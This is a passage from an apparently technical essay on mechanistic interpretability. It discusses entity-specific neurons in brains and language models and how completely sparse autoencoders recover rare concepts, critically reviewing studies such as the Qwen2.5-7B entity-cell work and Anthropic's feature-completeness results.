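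A patient sees only about 100 pictures, however, so the same neuron might respond to many things the patient wasn't shown. *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues) estimated how many from recordings of 1,425 neurons. With a strict threshold for a response, the best estimate was that a neuron responds to 0.54% of the things a person knows. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, that is about 50 to 150 per neuron. The region has about a billion neurons, so each thing would activate roughly 5 million of them. The paper treats these figures as upper limits, partly because the pictures showed things the patients knew well.

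If each thing had only one neuron, finding it in these recordings would also have been very unlikely. An average session covered 42 neurons and 88 pictures, so the chance of finding a neuron that matched one of the pictures would be about 42 × 88 / 10⁹, or 1 in 270,000. In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) call the grandmother-cell interpretation of these very selective neurons unlikely. Some of the neurons respond to more than one thing, and these are often related. Rey and colleagues mention one that responded to both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and another that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

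Part of the disagreement is about what "grandmother cell" means. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, argues that these neurons are grandmother cells because the activity of a single one has a meaning. Someone who requires exactly one neuron per concept would disagree. For language models, it helps to ask separately how many neurons respond to an entity and how many entities each neuron responds to.

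### Neurons for facts and for famous people

In an early study, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT, a model that fills in blanks, for neurons that express particular facts. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored each MLP neuron by how the probability of the right answer changed as they raised the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the same fact.

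Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. They had adjusted a threshold until the average fell between 2 and 5, so the small number largely reflects that choice. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%, though the scoring method had selected the neurons for having this kind of effect.

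Knowledge neurons don't represent entities such as Ireland. Their average activation was 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both the subject and the hidden answer, but 0.019 on texts that mentioned the subject alone. It is also doubtful that they store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the same method on grammar and found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the search on 20 prompts in one layer and found eight neurons that each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Switching off the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, so those neurons probably weren't storing it.

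Testing neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that matter. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports pairs of neurons where suppressing either one has little effect, but suppressing both makes the model much less likely to give the right answer.

The first convincing examples of neurons that respond to a particular person came from a vision model. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One neuron responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to an image of the word "spider". Every version of CLIP they examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. They labelled about 650 images that activated one such neuron to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that produced activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The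 neuron responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the vast majority of people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them by combining neurons, often for related things. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Pence. Which people get a neuron varies between models, but seems to depend on how often they appear in the training data and how strongly people react to them. Frequency doesn't explain everything, since every model had a neuron for Australia but some apparently had none for the UK. The paper suggests that the UK may be easier to represent with a neuron for Europe.

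### Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B

The best evidence for such neurons in language models comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to an entity whatever the text says about it. For Donald Trump, their prompts included "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every neuron's activation a at the last token of the name and standardised it:

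z = (a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 generic prompts. They then gave each neuron a stability score for the entity:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell. Suppose one neuron has z-values of 10 and 12 on two prompts, while another has 2 and 20. Both have a mean of 11, but the first scores 121 / 1 = 121 and the second scores 121 / 9 ≈ 13. The two formulas also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

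Yona and colleagues applied this method to 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA, in seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The set included 48 people, 82 places and many film titles. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. In that model, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for all but two entities, "Power" and "Saw", which are ordinary words as well as titles. This fits the evidence that early MLPs add information about an entity at the last token of its name.

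One way to test whether the model uses a neuron is to multiply its activation by progressively lower numbers, from 1 to −3. Obama's neuron was number 10,941 in layer 2. At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on a scale anchored by the model's performance with unfamiliar names, while recall of facts about Trump fell only to 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, suppression substantially reduced recall of the entity without making the model malfunction.

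They next tried to produce an entity from its cell alone. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the token "X" the average vector for an entity. They then set one cell to a value based on its activation for the missing entity. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. The results have several denominators:

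| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cells that passed the suppression test | 131 of 200 |
| Questions about those 131 entities that the model answered when given the name | 109 of 262 |
| Those 109 questions answered with the average vector only | 1.8% |
| Those 109 questions answered after injecting a wrong entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Those 109 questions answered after injecting the right cell | 63.3% |
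| Entities in this smaller set that passed with one cell | 41 of 79 |

Using several cells raised the last figure only to 42. Both conditions start from the same average vector, so the difference between 63.3% and 1.8% is strong evidence that the cells' outputs carry information about particular entities.

The neurons also respond to more than one spelling. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. After the additional training that turns Qwen2.5-7B into a chat model, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron.

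### How much the interventions show

A neuron can pass the suppression test even if the model doesn't need it. A multiplier of 0 would switch the neuron off, but a multiplier of −3 makes it write three times its normal output in the opposite direction, which changes the activation four times as much as switching it off. A model with another route to facts about Obama might still recall them with the Obama neuron switched off, but fail when that neuron's output is reversed and amplified.

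The injection test is also generous. If m is the cell's value in the average vector and v its value for the chosen entity, Yona and colleagues set it to

m + α(v − m)

The researchers tried nine values of α from 1 to 200 and used the best one for each entity. At α = 1 the neuron has its usual value, but at 200 it is far outside its normal range. They acknowledge that choosing α this way can make the results look better than a fixed value would. The average vector also supplies the features popular entities share, so the neuron only has to make the model treat "X" as this entity instead of a typical one.

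The tests also don't show what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Obama's neuron might add a direction that the model uses only for him, or a mixture of directions for "American", "president" and "Michelle". Either could produce his wife's name. As with the learned embeddings of Ravfogel and colleagues, weights specific to one entity can produce a combination of broader features. If the neuron adds a mixture, it would be dedicated to Obama inside the MLP, but the residual stream might have no direction for him alone.

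The choice of neurons is also somewhat fragile, because Yona and colleagues report using two prompts per entity. Among roughly 530,000 neurons, some will have almost equal z-values on two prompts by luck, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation inflates the score. This could explain why some of the 69 neurons failed the suppression test. The score also doesn't compare an entity with other entities, so showing that a neuron is selective requires a separate test.

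Results from other model families are much weaker. In the following table, an injection succeeds if it restores at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and beats both controls by a set margin. The counts cover every entity whose cell passed the suppression test. By this count, Qwen2.5-7B has 75 successes out of 131, and 74 of these need only one cell.

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, of 200 | Entities with successful injection |
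|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Candidate cells in these other families usually lie deeper and are spread over more layers. In OLMo, suppressing the target's cell also reduced recall of the control entity. Qwen3-8B, a newer relative of Qwen2.5, also has early cells, but its causal results are more mixed. Some models therefore seem to learn single-neuron access to famous entities, but it does not seem to be a general property of transformers. The other models may use several neurons per entity, or have enough redundant routes that changing one neuron has little effect.

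### Three pairs of entities with the same cell

The full list of cells for Qwen2.5-7B contains three pairs of entities that share a top cell:

- Japan and the Empire of Japan (layer 1, neuron 7,726)
- Troy and Helen of Troy (layer 2, neuron 17,460)
- Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid (layer 2, neuron 10,473)

The shared neuron passed the suppression test for both members of the Japan and Madrid pairs. Suppressing the Madrid neuron impairs recall about both the city and the club, so it doesn't meet the requirement that removing a dedicated unit should affect only one concept. The neuron shared by Troy and Helen passed the test for Troy but failed it for Helen.

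These neurons might represent clusters of associated things, like the human neuron that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow. This is plausible for Japan and its former empire. But both names in each pair end in the same word, and Yona and colleagues measure activations at the last token. The neurons might therefore be responding mainly to "Japan", "Troy" and "Madrid", with later layers distinguishing, for example, the city from the club.

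Elsewhere on the list, Mexico and New Mexico have different top cells, so the last word alone doesn't always determine the cell. New York and New York City also have different top cells, as do Jesus and "Jesus in Islam", so a close relationship between two entities is evidently not enough for them to share one. The three pairs that do share a cell are consistent with a mixture of name recognition and entity recognition, which is plausible so early in the model. A useful test would be to suppress Madrid's cell and then ask about Atlético using a nickname that doesn't contain "Madrid".

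The Obama example has a related weakness. Trump is an easy control because he has a different name and a different neuron. Michelle Obama would be a harder control because she shares the surname. For our Camden street, a convincing test would need to show that the next street along is unaffected, and preferably also a street with the same name in a different borough.

A model can also distinguish entities without giving each one a neuron. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well mentions of the same entity cluster together and stay apart from mentions of others. When they compressed Llama-2-7B's activations from 4,096 dimensions to the 20 that best separated the entities, the clustering score fell only 3%, to 0.90 out of 1. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly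 separate by layer 8.

Thousands of entities cannot each have a separate axis in a twenty-dimensional space, so they must share dimensions, much like the objects in the dense code. Reading out which entity a text mentions therefore requires neither a neuron for that entity nor a direction perpendicular to all the others. The activations may still contain entity-specific components outside this space.

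### Signals that an entity is familiar

Some units respond to known entities in general rather than to one particular entity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For each type of entity, it scored how well each latent separated known entities from unknown ones, then looked for latents whose lowest score across the types was still high. The best such latents were in the middle layers. Some were active for known entities of many types, and others for unknown entities.

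As a check, the same study used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" latents were active more often on these titles, and the "known" latents less often. The titles may still have overlapped with older text, but several models showed the same pattern.

A latent that is active for both a famous footballer and a famous song cannot identify either, but it can look entity-specific if the test compares one famous person with invented names. Waydo and colleagues raised the similar possibility that some neurons in the human recordings might signal that a picture is familiar or recent rather than who is in it. Yona and colleagues' wrong-cell control guards against this mistake, because a general familiarity signal should work equally well whichever famous entity it came from.

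Familiarity signals could still be useful for studying rare entities. If a "known" latent responds to a real but obscure street and not to similar invented names, the model has probably stored something about the street. But the latent wouldn't show what it has stored or whether the street has its own direction.

### More entities than neurons

In the human brain, a billion neurons are available for at most 30,000 recognisable things, which is more than 30,000 neurons for each thing. Language models can store information about more entities than they have neurons, as the biography experiments suggested for GPT-2. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, of which some 114,000 are in the six layers where nearly all the entity cells appeared. As an illustration, at the same 27 parameters per person, just 1% of the model's 7 billion parameters could store information about 2.6 million people,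 or 23 for every neuron in those six layers.

Neurons that specialise are therefore likely to respond to frequent entities. CLIP shows this tendency, and in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, the rarest features were the last to get their own neurons. Rare entities would have to share neurons, either through superposition or as combinations of broader features. The experiments on entity cells don't distinguish between these possibilities, because all 200 entities are popular and the method identifies individual neurons.

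Applying the same search to a rare entity could easily mislead researchers, because the ranking always returns a top neuron, even if the model has never seen the name. For an obscure village called Troy, that neuron might be the one for the ancient city. PopQA includes less popular entities, so researchers could repeat the suppression and injection tests at different levels of popularity. They would probably need a model that knows more, since Qwen2.5-7B answered only 109 of the 262 questions about even the famous entities whose neurons had passed the first test.

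Failing to find a neuron for a concept is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. The researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and CLIP's representation of the city did not break down neatly into neurons for broader concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP represents San Francisco as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated form.

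## How many rare concepts sparse autoencoders find

If CLIP represents San Francisco as a direction across many neurons, a search through single neurons will miss it. A sparse autoencoder might find it, because its latents can lie along any direction. To measure the autoencoder's coverage, researchers can take a list of concepts that the model represents and calculate the share that have a matching latent.

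### Looking for boroughs and chemical elements

Templeton and colleagues measured how many concepts had their own latent in each of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a Richard Feynman latent, they gave the model the words "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then described what each one responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out Feynman. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely count, but "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not.

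The test was lenient because it counted latents that represent only part of a concept. But it could miss a latent outside the top five, though this is less likely when the prompt contains little besides the concept's name.

The model can list all 32 London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they found. But the model might represent some boroughs only as combinations of broader features, in which case those boroughs would have no latents of their own to find.

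They then tested 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other common meanings, and estimated how often each occurs by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for the name with a space on either side. This estimate is rough because it misses names followed by a comma and counts every use of "lead" as the metal. Even so, elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not.

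### A frequency threshold that depends on the dictionary

For each dictionary, there was a frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent. This threshold was similar for all four categories, and slightly lower than one divided by the number of alive latents. A latent counted as alive if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The following table works out what the rule implies:

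| Latents in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Alive latents | One over alive latents, as mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 85 |

The chance of finding a latent for a concept rises gradually with the concept's frequency, so the threshold isn't sharp. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They speculate that this follows from Zipf's law, by which the n-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. The rarest concept in a dictionary of the N most common concepts would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

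The paper gives the example of a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to include it, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were again dead, it would need almost three billion in total. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, even a billion latents would have about 8 trillion weights, since each latent has one vector in the encoder and one in the decoder.

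The dictionary would also need more training data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so increasing both 83-fold would multiply compute by almost 7,000. A dictionary would need about 330 million alive latents to include our Camden street, which is mentioned three times per billion tokens.

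The count of alive latents is unreliable for very rare concepts. A latent that responded only to a concept with one mention per billion tokens would have about a 1% chance of being active in a sample of 10 million, so it would almost certainly be counted as dead even if it worked perfectly. Some of the 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary could be latents like this, though Templeton and colleagues expect that better training could reduce the number of dead latents.

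It is also unclear whether the threshold depends on how often a concept appears in the SAE's training data or in the model's. The SAE's training text was very similar to the text used to train Claude 3 Sonnet, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the threshold depends on the SAE's data, researchers could find a rare concept by training a specialised SAE on text that mentions it often. This would not help if the model's training data mentioned the concept too rarely for the model to form a direction for it.

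### The "dark matter" argument

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results and ideas, Olah extends the argument from boroughs to much smaller places. The largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. A neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, so the model should have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, or more than a billion. Olah suggests that most of a neural network's features might be "dark matter", too rare for current methods to detect.

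A model that knows a hundred places must have a hundred features for them only if each place has its own feature, which is doubtful for intersections. If ten streets cross ten others, they form a hundred intersections, but a model with features for the twenty streets could represent each intersection as a pair of streets. Coffee shops don't have this grid structure, but seven yes-or-no features could in principle tell a hundred of them apart. Even to store an arbitrary fact about a shop, such as the year it opened, a model doesn't need a direction for that shop, as the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues showed.

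Olah also points out that the dictionary has no latent for him, although Claude has learned who he is. He suggests that models may have features for memorised passages, which would be numerous and extremely rare. A feature for one memorised passage is harder to replace with a combination of broad features, because the next word may not be predictable from general patterns.

The argument is a good reason to think that Claude knows about far more things than the dictionary has latents for, but it isn't a reliable way to estimate how many features are missing. The dictionary could be missing more than a billion dedicated features, or a much smaller number of fairly specific shared ones, such as features for individual streets and types of shop.

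Even if there were 1.3 billion missing features, each present once per billion tokens, a token would contain only 1.3 of them on average. The largest dictionary activated up to 300 latents per token. An SAE could therefore omit all the missing features and still reconstruct most activations almost as well as if it included them.

### Why common features can use up the latents

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as a fixed supply of latents to divide among features. They assume that each latent serves only one feature, and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. By Pythagoras, the squared reconstruction error on any activation is then the sum of the errors on the features present. The sparsity penalty splits in the same way. If feature i is present in a share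 pᵢ of activations and has nᵢ latents, the average loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on feature i when it is present. The best dictionary makes this sum as small as possible, subject to the n's adding up to the total number of latents, N.

In the simplest case, each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength. When a feature is present, its loss is 1 if it has no latent. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, leaving only a sparsity penalty λ, and more latents for the same feature don't help. Giving feature i a latent therefore reduces the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the probability that the feature is present, so the best dictionary of N latents has one for each of the N most common features. This agrees with what Templeton and colleagues observed, and it means that a larger dictionary always reaches rarer concepts.

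In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reach a similar conclusion without requiring perpendicular features. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, a dictionary too small for all of them will approximately recover the most common ones, given suitable sparsity and sufficiently varied data. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. At every level of the place and species hierarchies, one of the two largest dictionaries had the best recovery.

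In this theory, the SAE's own training data determines which features count as common. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text, 26–59% of the features matched between any two SAEs. The mismatches suggest that the text matters, but SAEs trained on the same text from different random starting points also learn somewhat different features.

Michaud and colleagues are more concerned about features that can't be reduced to a single direction. For example, a model might represent the time of the week as a position on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle, the SAEs divided it into arcs, with one latent for each. Increasing the number of latents from 4 to 8 and then to 24 shortened the arcs and lowered the loss slightly each time. If the circular feature appears often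 enough, using another latent on it can lower the loss more than using that latent for a rare concept.

If the loss on a curved feature falls in proportion to 1/n^β, where n is the number of latents representing it, one more latent lowers the loss by about β/n^(1+β). When β is small, this reduction shrinks slowly as n grows. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature was curved and the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5. With 100 million latents, the dictionary found only 3 million features, because nearly all the latents went to the curved one.

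The same result follows from a short calculation. At the optimum, the last latent given to the curved feature saves as much as the last one given to a new feature. Measuring frequencies relative to the most common feature gives

β / n^(1+β) = 1 / i^1.5

For β = 0.05 and n close to 100 million, the left side is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so i is about 2.9 million. The other 97 million latents represent the curved feature.

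If every feature is curved and the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i^(1+α), then when α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. When β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder with ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features.

The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet is compatible with this. The left side of the equation above is also the frequency of the rarest feature the dictionary finds. With β = 0.05, this frequency falls almost in proportion to 1/n, much as the measured threshold did.

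Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way, because they don't know α and β. They estimate α at 0.5–0.7 from how quickly latent frequencies fall in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Gemma 2. This estimate seems to contain an error, because they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 but define the slope as −(1 + α), which would make α negative and such waste less likely. They also mention a much more speculative estimate of 0.07–0.34, based on how quickly language models improve with size.

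The value of β depends on the shape of the feature. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, it was about 0.05, and some spheres could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss stopped falling. But when the features also varied in strength, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension, so an eight-dimensional feature would use only about 16. Gemma Scope provides further evidence against the worst case, because few of its latents point in almost the same direction as a neighbour, and many should if thousands of them were covering one curved feature.

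### What dictionaries leave out of the activations

The reconstructions for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% missing. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call all of the missing variance "dark matter" and find that much of it follows a simple pattern, so rare concepts without latents may not account for all of it.

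Engels and colleagues took SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and calculated the error on each activation, x − x̂, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. They then fitted a linear map to predict this error from x. The map explained about half of the variance in the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A linear probe also predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. They interpret these results to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of the activation space, because the error would be surprisingly predictable if it came only from scattered, unrelated rare features.

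Larger dictionaries had smaller errors but mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents per token was fixed. Engels and colleagues therefore suspect that this part contains few undiscovered features. When they trained a new SAE on it, its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable than those from the predictable part.

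If the trend continues, even an enormous dictionary would leave some of each activation unexplained. Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so a search through latents alone misses information that the model uses. This information could include traces of rare concepts, but an average over 247,000 activations can't show whether it does, because a concept mentioned three times per billion tokens would almost certainly not appear among them.

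### Tests with a known list of features

Nobody has a complete list of Claude's features, but researchers can generate artificial activations from features they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The most common was present in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, the average number of features present.

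All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, similar to the figure for Claude 3 Sonnet. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

A threshold of one over the number of latents would be 1 in 3,200 here, and about 54% of the features were more common than that. The TopK SAE recovered fairly close to that share, but the others recovered far less, so the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't hold in general. The test was also unusually hard. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is about √20/√100 ≈ 0.45 of a feature's strength, compared with the 0.27 calculated earlier for 300 features in 4,096 dimensions. Rarity wasn't the only problem, because even when all the features were equally common,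 one of the other SAE types found only 3 of the 3,200, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur only together with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". None of the five types of SAE tested recovered the features perfectly. The type whose latents best matched the true features reconstructed the activations poorly, so good reconstruction is a weak sign of good coverage in this test too. The rarest features have a frequency of 1 in 2,000 before adjusting for their dependence on broader ones, which is still hundreds of thousands of times the frequency of our street.

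### How often a latent is active when its concept is present

A match in the completeness study means that the latent was active on one prompt containing the concept's name. It does not measure the latent's sensitivity, which is how often the latent is active when the concept is present. In Anthropic's updates, Turner, Jermyn and Batson examined the sensitivity of four latents that Templeton and colleagues had used as clear examples. For each concept, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for relevance to the concept, then checked whether the latent was active anywhere in the most relevant snippets.

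Most of the time, the latent for a concept was inactive on text that clearly involved that concept. The latent for brain sciences was inactive throughout a passage on proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. The latent for transit infrastructure missed a discussion of tunnel-boring machines, and the one for tourist attractions missed a description of Angkor Wat. Because these concepts are broad, other latents may cover the missed examples. The researchers found one that tended to be active near the word "brain" where the brain sciences latent was not, but they could not find a group of interpretable latents that fully accounted for every clear example of a concept.

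The 160,000 snippets contained too few mentions of the fourth concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, to give a result. They total about 20 million tokens, in which we would expect 0.06 mentions of our Camden street. Measuring sensitivity for rare concepts this way would therefore take far more text.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generate examples instead of searching for them. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a latent, have it write 10 similar ones, and calculate the latent's sensitivity, which is the share of the new texts that also activate it. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These figures are much higher than might be expected from the results for Claude, partly because the new texts resemble the particular examples that activate a latent and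 don't cover everything its label could mean.

Of the 1,347 latents with clear descriptions (interpretability scores of at least 0.9), 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts. When people compared texts that had failed to activate a latent with its usual examples, they rated 79% of the texts indistinguishable from those examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it.

Tian and colleagues tested only latents with at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or 7,500 per billion. They also required latents to stay active on shortened examples. Together, these requirements excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs. The average therefore leaves out the latents most likely to represent rare entities.

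Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, compared common and less common latents in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. They measured sensitivity by paraphrasing texts and checking which latents stayed active. As the SAEs grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and kept more of them active at once, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for the less common latents, but only from 0.998 to 0.956 for the common ones.

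They attribute the difference to the cutoff. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents. Less common latents often barely make the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push them out even if the activation still contains evidence of the concept. In their largest SAE, 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

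The two studies differ on what lowers sensitivity. Huang and colleagues found that increasing k, the number of active latents, from 32 to 128 reduced sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497 for less common latents, while dictionary size had almost no effect. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries and higher in SAEs with more active latents. The studies used different models and measures, and neither result extends to truly rare concepts. The "rare" latents in the GPT-2 experiment were active on 0.5–5% of activations, or at least 5 million per billion activations.

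A dictionary can include a latent for a borough that activates on the borough's name but often stays inactive when a text describes the borough without naming it. A coverage count based on names would still count that borough as covered.

### How many matches arise by chance

A larger dictionary also has more chances to match a concept by accident. To test how much the usual measures depend on what an SAE has learned, Korznikov and colleagues froze some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to those values, and trained the rest. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. A latent can apparently respond to a recognisable topic even if its direction is largely arbitrary. The completeness study had no such control, so its counts may overstate how many of the model's own directions the dictionaries found.

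The clearest measurements with a control come from vision models, not language models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on image representations from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the latents with people's labels for photographs, such as the colour and pattern of a bird's breast. Larger SAEs matched the labels better even when untrained, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE from that of a trained SAE of the same size.

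After this correction, larger dictionaries were not always better. On the bird photographs with CLIP, one type of SAE did best with 256 latents and another with 512, though sizes up to 4,096 were tested. Klotz and colleagues also edited photographs to change a single attribute and checked whether the matching latents responded. For TopK SAEs, the response became much weaker as dictionaries grew, even while the matches with the labels were still improving.

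All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same representations, so the matched latents did not recover all the information about the attributes that the representations contained. Groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than the best single latent did. A count that requires one latent per concept would therefore miss some attributes that several latents together match fairly well.

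## Whether the features that autoencoders find are themselves combinations

In a coverage count, each matching latent counts as a concept that the dictionary has found inside the model. This may be wrong, because the sparsity penalty can lead an SAE to learn a single latent for a combination that the model stores only as separate parts.

### Why a larger dictionary learns "blue square"

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three colours and three shapes. Suppose a model has six perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a blue square as blue + square. A dictionary with six latents, one per direction, reconstructs every coloured shape perfectly. A dictionary with nine latents, one per coloured shape, is just as accurate but represents a blue square with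 one active latent instead of two. As in the earlier German physicist example, this lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to about 1.41.

The six-latent dictionary matches the model, but the nine-latent one has lower loss. Capping the number of active latents in an SAE also favours merging, since replacing two latents with one allows another to be active. But merging takes up dictionary space. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes need 200 separate latents but 10,000 merged ones, so we expect an SAE to merge only the combinations that occur often, and to merge more of them as its dictionary grows. A larger dictionary could therefore be further from the model's own code than a smaller one.

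### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

To find out what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They used a method called stitching, which inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent duplicates information already in the smaller dictionary. They call it a reconstruction latent, and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

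There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers sorted latents by cosine similarity. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, or 0.4 for the SAEs they tested on Gemma 2. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest, and adding them all cut the error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 on text where this latent was inactive to 3.29 where it was active, while the larger SAE's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

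Many of the other latents were close to a single latent in the smaller dictionary, but some were close to several, as a latent for "blue square" would be. Swapping in reconstruction latents almost always reduced the number of active latents, as we would expect from the coloured-shape example.

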